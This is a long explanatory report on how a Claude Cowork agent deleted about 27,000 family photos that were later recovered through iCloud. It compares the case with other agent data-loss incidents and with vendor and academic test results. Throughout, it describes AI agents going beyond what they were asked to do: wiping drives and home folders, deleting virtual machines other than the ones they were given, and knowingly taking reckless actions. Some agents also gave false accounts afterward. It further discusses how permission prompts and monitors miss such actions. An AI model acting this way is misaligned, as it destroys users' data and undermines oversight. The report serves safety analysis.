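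Claude Code originally asked the user before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic considered this workable because most Claude Code users were developers, who know what `rm -rf` does. It didn't expect the same of Cowork's users, so it ran Cowork in a virtual machine, which set a fixed boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. But that boundary didn't protect files inside the folder the user had given Cowork access to. The main protection left for the photos there was a permission prompt, the kind of safeguard Anthropic had considered unsuitable for these users.

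### Was the deletion prompt in force?

Anthropic promised something like a deletion prompt from the beginning. It wrote in its launch announcement that Claude would "ask before taking any significant actions", and warned that it could delete local files "if it's instructed to". TestingCatalog's report on the launch, *Anthropic debuts Cowork agent to automate your desktop work*, gave deleting files as an example of a significant action. In its tutorial for the research preview, Anthropic went further and told users that Cowork "asks permission before writing". That can't have meant a separate request for every change, because in the run on 2,200 files described earlier, the user approved a plan and Cowork then moved files hundreds at a time.

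Users' reports also suggest that Cowork asked before deleting. In the same run, it asked several times before removing old installers, and it asked Davidov about the Office files.

These accounts don't show what would have happened if the agent had not asked for permission. An agent can ask in two ways. The model may write a question in the chat, perhaps because its standing instructions tell it to. With this safeguard, nothing stops the command if the model fails to recognize that the step needs approval. Alternatively, the app can block deletions until the user clicks a button. This block works whatever the model does, but how much it protects the user depends on what the click allows.

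The clearest description of a button is in the 8 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, nine months after the deletion. It tells users that they must select "Allow" before Claude can delete files permanently, and that Claude always asks, "in any mode". By 24 November Anthropic had changed this to "by default" and added that the protection doesn't cover computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate the screen directly. Because the wording changed this much in about two weeks, it is weak evidence for what the app did in February.

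The description of Cowork's deletion prompt closest in time to the incident comes from Zilliz, a database company. In a Q&A page from mid-February 2026, after the photos were lost, Zilliz wrote that Cowork "is designed to require explicit user permission before permanent deletion". Zilliz did not say whether it had tested the claim.

Pluto Security found 174 settings that Anthropic could change remotely without a software update, including some for warnings about destructive commands. Two people with the same version of the app could therefore have had different protections, so knowing the exact version might not be enough to determine which protections were active in this case.

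Cowork probably did ask before at least some deletions in early February. Whether the app enforced this is unknown.

### What did one approval cover?

The scope of the approval is also undocumented for February. It matters because each possibility gives a different account of what failed.

| If Davidov's approval covered | The agent could then delete | The loss of the photos would mean |
|---|---|---|
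| Only the Office files | Those files | Davidov gave another approval that he didn't mention, or the check missed the script's command |
| One folder | Anything in that folder | The prompt worked as designed, if the photos were in that folder |
| The whole session | Anything in any granted folder | The prompt worked as designed, wherever the photos were |
| Nothing, because the request was only a question in the chat | Anything in any granted folder, whatever he answered | No technical barrier existed |

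Davidov mentioned only one permission request. If his approval had covered only the Office files, deleting the photos would have required a second request, which suggests that the approval was broader. But his thread was short, and he may have forgotten a second request or left it out.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the prompt may have approved deletion for a whole folder. In its May 2026 article, Anthropic listed three settings that each apply to an entire shared folder: read-only, read-write and "read-write-no-delete". If the prompt worked by switching a folder from "read-write-no-delete" to read-write, permission to delete one temporary file would also have allowed Claude to delete everything else in the folder. Anthropic has not said that the prompt worked this way, or that these settings existed in February.

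The repeated requests about the installers are slight evidence that approval did not last for the whole session, because if it had, one "yes" should have been enough. But the requests may have been questions the model chose to write, not permission prompts.

Limiting an approval to particular files is also difficult to build. The agent may delete files through a script, which doesn't necessarily list the files it will remove. For example, `rm -rf photos` names only the folder, whether it is empty or holds 20,000 files. The software would have to work out in advance what the script will delete, or check each deletion as it happens. Approving a whole folder is much simpler for the software and interrupts the user less often.

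The explanation may have been in a log on the family's Mac. Pluto Security found that Cowork saved a file named `audit.jsonl` for each session, listing every tool request and its result. If the February version did the same, the file would have contained the command that deleted the photos and probably some record of what Davidov had approved beforehand.

### The gap between the request and the power

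Word and Excel usually begin the names of their temporary files with `~$`. An agent could remove them from the current folder, and every folder inside it, like this:

```
find . -name '~$*' -delete
```

Davidov thought he was approving something like clearing away clutter. By the agent's account, the command that destroyed the photos was an `rm -rf` on a folder, which can remove 15 years of pictures. A folder setting that either permits or forbids deletion treats both actions alike. If Cowork used such a setting, Davidov's approval of a particular cleanup gave the agent a general power to delete.

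Anthropic has documented a similar problem in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. Although it is designed to check the scope of the user's consent, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

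A narrower prompt might not have saved the photos either. The agent later wrote that its script had treated the folder as empty. If Cowork had asked Davidov again before running the `rm -rf` command and described the folder that way, he would have had good reason to agree. Anthropic uses the term "honest mistakes" for cases in which an agent misjudges how much an action will affect. A permission request based on the agent's own description passes that misjudgment on to the user. It helps only if it also shows information the agent didn't supply, such as the number of files in the folder.

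### Why reading the command may not help

Showing the command itself would avoid that problem, but only for users who can read it. In its May article, Anthropic gave this example of a command that a non-technical user shouldn't be expected to judge:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

`find .` searches the current folder and everything inside it. `-name "*.tmp"` limits the search to names that end in .tmp, and the rest of the command runs `rm` on each result. Without the `-name` filter, the command would delete every file it found. A person who doesn't know the notation can't tell that this filter protects the other files. The command also doesn't show which folder it will search, because the dot stands for whichever folder the shell is in at that moment.

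For this reason, experience with the shell isn't always enough. A programmer who sees `rm -rf photos` knows that it deletes a folder, but not whether the folder is empty. In the invented script from the previous section, the last line would have been harmless if the line before it had moved the photos. Only a reader who knew that the disk ignored letter case could have noticed the error. Davidov's firm builds its own AI agents, so he may have been better at reading commands than most Cowork users. It is unknown whether he saw any command before he agreed.

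Anthropic currently advises users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as access to files they didn't mention, rather than expect to check every command. If something looks wrong, they should stop the task. This can work when an agent gradually drifts from its task, but a command that deletes a folder on a modern Mac may finish within seconds. And if the user has asked Cowork to organize their desktop, a photo folder there isn't an unexpected place for it to work.

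### How carefully do people read permission requests?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic has released no comparable figures for Cowork.

Most of the commands people see are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Comparing permission requests with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to assess because they describe the whole job in ordinary language. But people also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

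Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people tire of permission requests. According to the August article, 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to Anthropic's May article, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

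Anthropic also reported an experiment that directly tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

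Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline within sessions is what one would expect if people gradually stop reading. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already passed 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

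The low overall rate is harder to dismiss, but it may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files, since the testers were working on someone else's project and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its automated check. But the testers had an easier task than many users face, because the command they saw was plainly dangerous, while a mistaken deletion can look routine.

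Davidov says he answered one permission request, which concerned temporary Office files. If it mentioned nothing else, he could have read it carefully and still not known that the photos were at risk.

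## Why could the photos be recovered?

The photos could be recovered because Apple keeps files on its servers for 30 days after they are removed from iCloud Drive, and Davidov called the company within that time. He had already ruled out the Trash, the live iCloud Drive folder, Time Machine and disk recovery software.

### The Trash and Time Machine

The photos weren't in the Trash because `rm -rf` bypasses it. If someone had deleted them in Finder, they would have gone to the Trash even though they were in iCloud Drive, according to iDownloadBlog.

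Davidov's wife didn't use Time Machine, and even if she had, the backup might have been incomplete. When a setting called Optimize Mac Storage is on, a Mac may keep only placeholders for some iCloud Drive files. A post in the forum thread *Does Time Machine backup iCloud Drive?* quotes Howard Oakley, who writes about macOS, as saying that such files are "no longer available for backup". With the setting off, Time Machine would have copied everything in the photo folder. Nobody has reported whether the family had it on.

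### How the deletion reached iCloud

Files on a Mac's desktop are in iCloud Drive only if the user has turned on the Desktop & Documents Folders setting. According to Apple's *Store files in iCloud Drive on Mac*, the setting moves both folders there. They still look like ordinary folders, and shell commands work on them as usual.

The photos were probably on a desktop with this setting turned on, though they could have been elsewhere in iCloud Drive.

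A deletion from a synced desktop spreads like this:

1. The agent's command removes the `photos` folder from the Mac.
2. A background program called `fileproviderd` detects the change. Borrill (2026), in *Why iCloud Fails*, identifies it as the program that does the syncing for iCloud Drive and for similar services such as Dropbox.
3. The program reports the change to Apple's servers. If the Mac is offline, this waits until it reconnects.
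4. Apple's servers take the photos out of iCloud Drive and keep them as recently deleted files.
5. Other devices on the same Apple account receive the change and remove their own copies.

The syncing software has to upload every local change and download every remote one, according to The Eclectic Light Company's explainer *File Provider and cloud services* (2026). Those changes include accidental deletions.

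Deletions also sync much faster than new photos, because the Mac has to upload the full contents of a new photo but only has to report that a deleted one is gone. This may be why iCloud had "already synced the new file structure" when Davidov looked. If the Mac had been offline when the agent ran the command, the photos would have stayed in iCloud Drive until it reconnected, and he could have downloaded them on another computer first.

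### Why Apple still had the files

The agent's command deleted the photos from the Mac but could not make Apple erase its own copies. On Apple's servers, a deletion works more like moving a file to the Trash. In an older MacMost video, *Recovering Deleted Files From iCloud Drive*, the presenter deletes several files from iCloud Drive, empties the Mac's Trash and then gets the files back through iCloud.

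Apple sets two conditions for recovery:

- Someone must have deleted the file within the last 30 days, either on iCloud.com or on a device with iCloud Drive turned on.
- Nobody can have permanently removed it since then. Apple lets users do this immediately, without waiting for the 30 days to pass, so a person clearing out old files could destroy the last copy.

In practice, a third condition is that the file must have reached Apple's servers. Apple says that when a user's iCloud storage is full, a new document stays on the Mac and uploads only when space becomes available. Borrill also describes files that get stuck in the "Uploading" state during large syncs. Borrill is promoting a rival network design and has a reason to stress iCloud's faults, but anyone relying on iCloud to hold thousands of photos would want to know whether the upload had finished.

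Apple documents two ways to recover deleted files on iCloud.com. Files deleted from iCloud Drive appear under Recently Deleted in the sidebar, and files deleted from other apps appear under Restore Files on the Data Recovery page. Davidov didn't say which one the support staff showed him. Before he called, he had concluded that the photos weren't in iCloud, so he either hadn't opened Recently Deleted or hadn't found them there.

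Recovery doesn't always restore every file. In the Apple forum post *Recovered files missing after iCloud recovery on multiple devices* (2025), a user describes deleting files on an old computer and losing them on every device. iCloud restored some of them, but many never reappeared, and Apple's phone support could not explain why. It's unclear from the post whether the missing files had been in iCloud Drive or how long ago the user had deleted them.

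### iCloud Drive and iCloud Photos

The word "photos" may lead people to look in the wrong part of iCloud, which is Apple's name for a group of services, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2024). iCloud Drive stores files and folders, while iCloud Photos syncs the picture library in Apple's Photos app. The two share a user's storage allowance, but a JPEG in a desktop folder belongs to iCloud Drive and doesn't appear in the Photos app unless someone imports it.

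Each service also has its own place for deleted items. The Photos app has a Recently Deleted album, where pictures normally stay for 30 days, according to a reply in the Apple forum thread *iPhone* (2026). Someone who had lost a desktop folder of pictures could find nothing in that album even though the files were still available through iCloud Drive.

The Photos app normally makes its own copies of pictures imported into it, and deleting the desktop folder would not have deleted those copies. Davidov's wife probably hadn't imported her camera pictures, since he mentioned no such copies and called the loss a near heart attack.

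### Why recovery software found nothing

Deleting a file doesn't necessarily erase its contents. On a traditional hard disk, `rm` removes the record of where the file is stored and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until the computer overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them by scanning the disk.

Modern Macs use solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in memory chips. An SSD has to erase a section of a chip before it can write new data there, so writing is faster if the section has already been erased. The computer therefore sends the drive a command called TRIM, which lists the blocks of storage that no longer hold files. The drive can then erase those blocks in the background.

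*SSD Forensic* (2023), a study of how investigators recover evidence from SSDs, reports that TRIM and the drive's own cleanup process can destroy deleted data. It also found that the usual methods for hard disks don't carry over to SSDs.

Sources disagree about how quickly this happens. A blog post on data recovery, *If your SSD was formatted, or you deleted files from your SSD* (2025), quotes an estimate by Ace Laboratory, a maker of recovery equipment, that complete erasure takes between 10 minutes and 24 hours. iBoysoft's *APFS Data Recovery on Mac* calls the wiping "instant". Both can be right, because many drives return only zeros for a block after receiving TRIM, even if the data is still on the chip. Recovery software would then read the block as empty.

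In its own test in May 2026, iBoysoft recovered nothing from a Mac's internal SSD but had a high success rate on an external SSD that didn't use TRIM. The company sells recovery software, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate its failure to recover files.

A specialist laboratory might try to read the chips directly before the drive erases them. Encryption makes this much harder on recent Macs. A commenter in *Can I recover files from a formatted ssd?*, another Apple forum thread, notes that Macs with Apple's own processors always encrypt their internal storage, even if the user has not turned on FileVault encryption.

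If the family used Optimize Mac Storage, the disk may also have held only placeholders without the photos' contents before the agent deleted anything. According to Borrill, a placeholder on a recent Mac appears in an ordinary folder listing but takes up no data blocks, so recovery software has nothing to recover after the placeholder is deleted.

Photos from a camera usually reach a Mac's disk before they reach iCloud. If macOS later removed their contents to save space, it freed their disk blocks, as `rm` does, and TRIM could have cleared those blocks months before Cowork existed. Macgasm's *How to Recover Files Deleted from iCloud Backup* notes that recovery software can restore a file only if the Mac once stored it locally and nothing has since overwritten it.

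Davidov's quoted posts don't mention how soon he ran the software, so it's unclear whether running it sooner would have helped.

### The same deletion under other conditions

If the photo folder had been on a desktop that didn't sync with iCloud, Apple's support staff could not have helped, because Apple would never have received the files. The command would still have bypassed the Trash, and there would still have been no Time Machine backup. All the photos would have been on the disk, since macOS replaces a file with a placeholder only when iCloud has a copy, but they would probably have been just as hard to recover from an internal SSD. The family would have had to look for old memory cards, another computer or pictures they had sent to friends.

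Suppose the folder did sync, but nobody noticed the loss until 31 days after the deletion. Apple's *Add your Desktop and Documents files to iCloud Drive* says that deleted files are removed after 30 days. If the agent deleted the photos on 6 February, that period ended around 8 March. The only synced copies left would have been on a device that had stayed offline since before the deletion, such as an old laptop. The family would have had to copy the photos off it before connecting it to the internet, because syncing would have deleted them there too.

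Recovery could have failed even on the first day if Claude Cowork had overwritten the photos instead of deleting them. Cameras often reuse names such as IMG_0001.jpg, so an agent that merges several photo folders with `mv` can overwrite one picture with another. Apple's recovery terms cover deleted files, but an overwritten photo still appears to exist under its old name. The family might have got back a folder in which other pictures had replaced some of the originals.

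### What the family had set up beforehand

The recovery depended on iCloud Drive, which someone in the family had turned on before Davidov opened Cowork. They had also either turned on syncing for the desktop or put the photos in another synced folder. People usually do this to reach their files from a phone or a second computer, but it also left Apple with a copy.

To recover the photos, the family also needed enough iCloud storage to hold them. If the roughly 27,000 recovered files averaged 5 MB, an ordinary size for a camera photo, they took up about 135 GB. Apple provides 5 GB free, so the family was almost certainly paying for more. On the free plan, most of the photos would have been only on the Mac, and Apple could not have restored them.

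The upload also had to finish before the agent ran its command. At 20 megabits per second, 135 GB takes about 15 hours. If the family had turned on syncing that afternoon, they could have recovered only the photos that had already uploaded to iCloud.

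## How often do agents delete files they should keep?

Nobody has published a figure for how often agents delete the wrong files in ordinary use. Users have posted hundreds of accounts of lost or damaged files, which show how such losses happen. AI companies and researchers have also measured how often models destroy data in tests, but most of those tests use tasks that are harder than organizing a desktop or that give the model more reason to destroy data.

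### Six other losses

In late 2025 a photographer in Greece used Antigravity, a coding agent from Google, to build a program that would sort his images by rating. According to PiunikaWeb, the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files but ran the delete command on his whole D: drive. The command bypassed the Windows Recycle Bin. The photographer, who gave his name only as Tassos M, had copies of most of his work on another drive. When he confronted the agent, it replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that". But he had turned on Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without asking for permission.

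A Cursor user lost about 80 GB of data because of faulty quotation marks in a command. In the forum thread *Agent wiped D*, the user describes asking the agent to delete some files it had downloaded. The deletion failed because one of the downloaded programs was still running and Windows had locked its files. The agent tried again with `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. It sent the command through one shell inside another and quoted the path incorrectly, so the command targeted the whole D: drive. Cursor ran it automatically. Cursor's support staff thought this sounded like a bug they were already tracking and said the user's setup was not to blame. The user later wrote that the data could not be recovered.

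OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed the cause of several losses in its coding agent, Codex. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had looked into "a handful of reports" of the model GPT-5.6 deleting files. Most of the losses happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off its sandbox. The model tried to change `$HOME`, a variable that holds the path to the user's home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This invented script shows one way that could happen:

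```
HOME=/tmp/work ./run_tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only while the program `run_tests` is running. By the second line, `HOME` again holds the path to the user's real home folder, so the command deletes that folder.

Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026).

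The developer Sebastien Guillemot also lost 700 GB of data to a mix-up over variables. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reports that he had asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files agents leave behind. Claude started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched to less capable models, ending with Opus 4.8. While running the safety test, Opus 4.8 deleted Guillemot's data folder and a week of work. The headline attributes the loss to a "variable collision", where two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

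In the same month, a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 deleted their Windows profile folder, which normally holds a user's documents and desktop, when they asked it for a backup. It then told them, "Sorry, typo." Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* suggests that the path's format confused the agent. Windows writes the location of users' folders as `C:\Users`, but the agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes it as `/c/Users`. The agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` to delete it.

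William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he asked Claude to renumber pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026). The agent apologized for deleting them "through my own carelessness", which doesn't explain the command.

### Which cases resemble the loss of the photos?

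| Case | Type of error | Loss | Who supports the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Ran a cleanup command on the whole drive | Contents of a D: drive, mostly backed up | The user, with screenshots; Google said it was investigating |
| Cursor | Lost the right path through faulty quoting | About 80 GB, unrecoverable according to the user | The user; staff suspected a known bug |
| Codex | Confused the home folder with a temporary one | Home folders | OpenAI |
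| Guillemot | Used one variable name for two things | 700 GB, including a week of work | The user only |
| Opus 5 backup | Mistook the user's folder for its own misplaced backup | A Windows profile folder | The user only, in one Reddit post |
| Baude | Deleted documents while renumbering pages | A syllabus and a year of notes, recovered | The user only |
| Cowork | Took a full folder for an empty one | About 27,000 files, recovered | The user, with a screenshot |

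The Opus 5 case is the closest match. In both cases, by the available accounts, the agent mistook a folder for its own leftovers or an empty folder and deleted it with `rm -rf`. Both agents were also working in an environment that named files differently from the user's own system. The evidence for the Opus 5 case is weak, though. The user wrote that the agent had deleted "my entire drive", but the command in the article would have deleted only one profile folder.

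The Codex losses are also similar, since the model meant to remove a temporary folder and removed the user's files instead. The main difference is the sandbox. Vaughan found that every GPT-5.6 deletion reported by July 2026 happened with full access and no sandbox. A sandbox limited to a project folder would have kept the agent out of the rest of the home folder. Davidov's agent almost certainly had a sandbox, but it could change the folder that held the photos.

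The Cursor case is less similar. The agent seems to have chosen the right folder, and the damage happened because the shell received a different path. Checking whether the folder was empty would not have helped. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* may have had the same problem. Codex deleted other files beside a project folder it was moving. The command in the post has a path with spaces inside two sets of quotation marks, which one shell can easily misread before passing the command to another. The user recovered the files from a network drive and a syncing program.

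Baude's case resembles Davidov's mainly in how it ended. Both men recovered their files because a syncing service still had copies.

Once a deletion starts, the user has little time to stop it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, the 27,000 files that Davidov recovered would have taken just under a minute to delete.

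### Patterns in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues' collection is the largest study of such reports. It contains 290 reports on 13 agent products, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it did any damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

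Deletion accounted for 39% of the confirmed incidents and attacks. Overwriting and other harmful changes accounted for 44%, and leaks of passwords and similar secrets made up the rest.

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues divide its wrong actions into three overlapping groups:

- In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal. Some agents deleted files when users had asked them to archive or rename them.
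- In 50, it understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.
- In 27, it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file whose name was `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead.

The last example might explain the stray `~/` in the command that deleted most of a Claude Code user's Mac in December 2025, but that is a guess.

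In another case from the collection, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Davidov's loss may have happened the same way if his approval to delete Office files covered a whole folder.

Davidov was also lucky that the agent told him about the mistake. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. It recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Of the losses whose outcome is known, 40% were at least partly permanent.

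### Why can't these reports give a rate?

The rate of loss is the number of losses divided by the number of tasks. The companies that run the agents could estimate the number of tasks, but the public reports don't include it. The 290 reports would be alarming if agents had completed 10,000 tasks in those two years, but reassuring at 10 billion.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.6 also don't show how often it deletes files it should keep. OpenAI found a "handful" of cases and said that they were extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. That may well be true, but the handful includes only the cases OpenAI had investigated, and "extremely rare" could mean anything from one task in ten thousand to one in a billion.

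The true number of losses is also unknown. Newspapers will report the loss of 15 years of photos, but someone who loses an old draft may ignore it, restore it from another computer's Trash or never notice. In 10% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, users discovered the harm only later. The true share must be higher, because people who never discovered a loss couldn't report it.

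The number of reports also depends on where people file them. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. A family using Cowork to tidy a desktop is unlikely to file a report there. The reliance on GitHub also makes it misleading to rank products by their number of reports. Claude Code has 97 and Codex has 61, but nobody can tell from these figures which is safer without knowing how much people used each one.

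Agents may not have caused some of the losses. A user in the Codex forum thread reports that a friend's Documents folder was emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app on a Mac. The sandbox was on, and the session log contained no command that deleted, moved or renamed anything in Documents except a temporary file in the project folder. The Trash changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation. The user suspects the app's setup process, which is plausible, but the friend could also have moved the files by accident. A count of agent deletions could easily include this case despite the lack of evidence in the log that the agent caused it.

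Another user in the thread claims that Codex wiped a computer and a phone, then spread the deletions to coworkers' devices and began deleting messages. Syncing could explain some of this, but not why opening a file on a coworker's device would delete that person's library, or why the messages disappeared. Someone who has just lost important files may blame the agent for every strange event on their devices.

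The risk may also differ greatly between users. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a thread on Google's developer forum, David_Alves reports losing files to Antigravity on two computers within about two months. Google's staff passed the case to internal teams, but no one in the thread confirmed the cause. If such losses are rare, the same person is unlikely to suffer two by chance alone. His settings or the kind of work he gave the agent may have made them more likely. Another user in the thread wrote that the problem had stopped after they blocked the agent's access to files outside its workspace. An average rate for all users would therefore be a poor guide to the risk for someone who gives an agent access to a whole drive.

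### What do OpenAI's tests show?

OpenAI and Anthropic release major new models with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026, about a day before Davidov posted his thread. The card warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation such as `rm -rf`.

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try something destructive when the user edited files while the agent was working. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes.

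OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results from this kind of test for four models. A score of 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol is the largest of the GPT-5.6 models and Luna is the smallest. The right-hand column matters because an agent that does nothing would preserve all of the user's data. Even the best models both protected the data and finished the job less than half the time.

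If the scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. That is about 40% more failures, though OpenAI calls the difference slight. Sol may have done worse because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, so it's hard to judge how much of the gap is chance.

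These percentages don't apply to normal use, because OpenAI deliberately placed the user's changes where they were likely to conflict with the agent's work. Overwriting someone's edits is also a different mistake from deleting a folder that the agent wrongly believes is empty, which is probably how the Davidovs lost their photos. A model could do well on this test and still make that second mistake.

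OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a broader test. The models worked in realistic office software, including email, project management and sales applications. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and included items that were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. With instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate was 0.0% for all the models.

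A result of 0.0% doesn't mean the risk is zero. If a model fails none of 200 tasks, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it used, so readers can't calculate this upper limit for its result.

### The closest thing to a real-world rate

OpenAI also tried to measure what its models do in everyday work. It took 54,218 tasks its employees had given Codex and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo only the final turn of each conversation. Another model simulated the results of their commands, and an automated monitor graded their actions on a scale from 0 to 4.

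Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, but also turning off monitoring and uploading sensitive data to services the user hasn't approved. Sol received 73 flags at this level, or about one in every 740 tasks. Astra received 34, or about one in every 1,600. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

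These figures are much lower than those from the trap-like tests and more relevant to ordinary use. They could overstate the number of deletions, since many of the flags concern something else. None of the four examples OpenAI published from Astra's flags involves deleting files.

But the method could miss the kind of error that Cowork seems to have made. The monitor looked for misbehavior in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a model mistakenly concludes that a folder is empty, its reasoning may look like careful tidying. The simulated results could also hide the mistake, unless the simulator reproduced how the real disk would behave. OpenAI's employees mostly used Codex for programming, so the tasks may have included few folders of family photos.

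OpenAI found at least one destructive cleanup while monitoring real internal work. A user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

### Anthropic's tests and academic benchmarks

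According to hugobowne's summary in *Overview*, destructive actions fell to 0.8% in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, from 25% for the model two generations earlier. The summary cites the model's system card. The earlier model would be Opus 4.5 if the one in between was Opus 4.6, and Davidov may have used Opus 4.5, but nobody has confirmed either point.

The 25% can't be the failure rate in normal use. Few people would keep using a product that destroyed something in one of every four tasks, and reviewers who tried Cowork in January 2026 generally found that it sorted their files without trouble. The fall to 0.8% is still encouraging because it suggests that training can remove most of the failures a given test detects. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the companies designed their tests separately.

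Anthropic rated the later Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in its overall assessment of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users want. It found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. An analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as violations while carrying them out. In the Cowork case, by contrast, the agent seems to have thought that the folder contained nothing of value. Training a model to respect limits might reduce knowing violations without doing much to prevent mistakes like the one in the Cowork case.

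Academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, provide a check on what companies report about themselves. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), published in October, tested coding agents for actions beyond what the user had requested. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. That was the worst result, so the figure for a typical agent was lower, and changing a file can be far less serious than deleting it. The agents often appeared to have completed their tasks, so a user who checked only the requested work would not have seen the other changes.

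The researchers also inspected runs by hand and found that agents tended to act before looking closely enough at the files involved. The same general weakness can lead an agent to delete a folder it wrongly assumes is empty.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for harmless requests that lead computer-operating agents to do harm. Its list of possible harms includes deleting a file, renaming one and reorganizing a user's folders without authorization. It shows that an agent can do harm without being attacked or given a malicious instruction. But because the researchers were searching for requests that cause failures, the number they found is weak evidence of how often an ordinary request would cause one.

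### Are newer models safer?

Newer models generally do better, but not every release is an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol preserved users' data slightly less often than GPT-5.5, and it more often took severe unwanted actions in OpenAI's simulation of internal work. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol in both the office test and the simulation. In Anthropic's figures, destructive actions fell steeply by April 2026, but a later model had a slightly worse overall assessment.

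The decline in GPT-5.6's results turned out to be a useful warning. OpenAI wrote in its system card, dated 9 July 2026, that the model tended to go beyond what users intended and that people should supervise it on long coding tasks. A week later, Willison published OpenAI's explanation of the deleted home folders. The lower score didn't specifically predict the `$HOME` error, which the data test didn't measure, but a model that is slightly more willing to act without asking has more chances to make any kind of mistake.

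Better models may also lead people to take more risks. As agents become more capable, users give them longer tasks and watch them less closely. A model that makes half as many errors per task will cause as many losses if people use it for twice as many tasks, and the losses will be worse if they also give it access to more important files.

### How a rare error produces many losses

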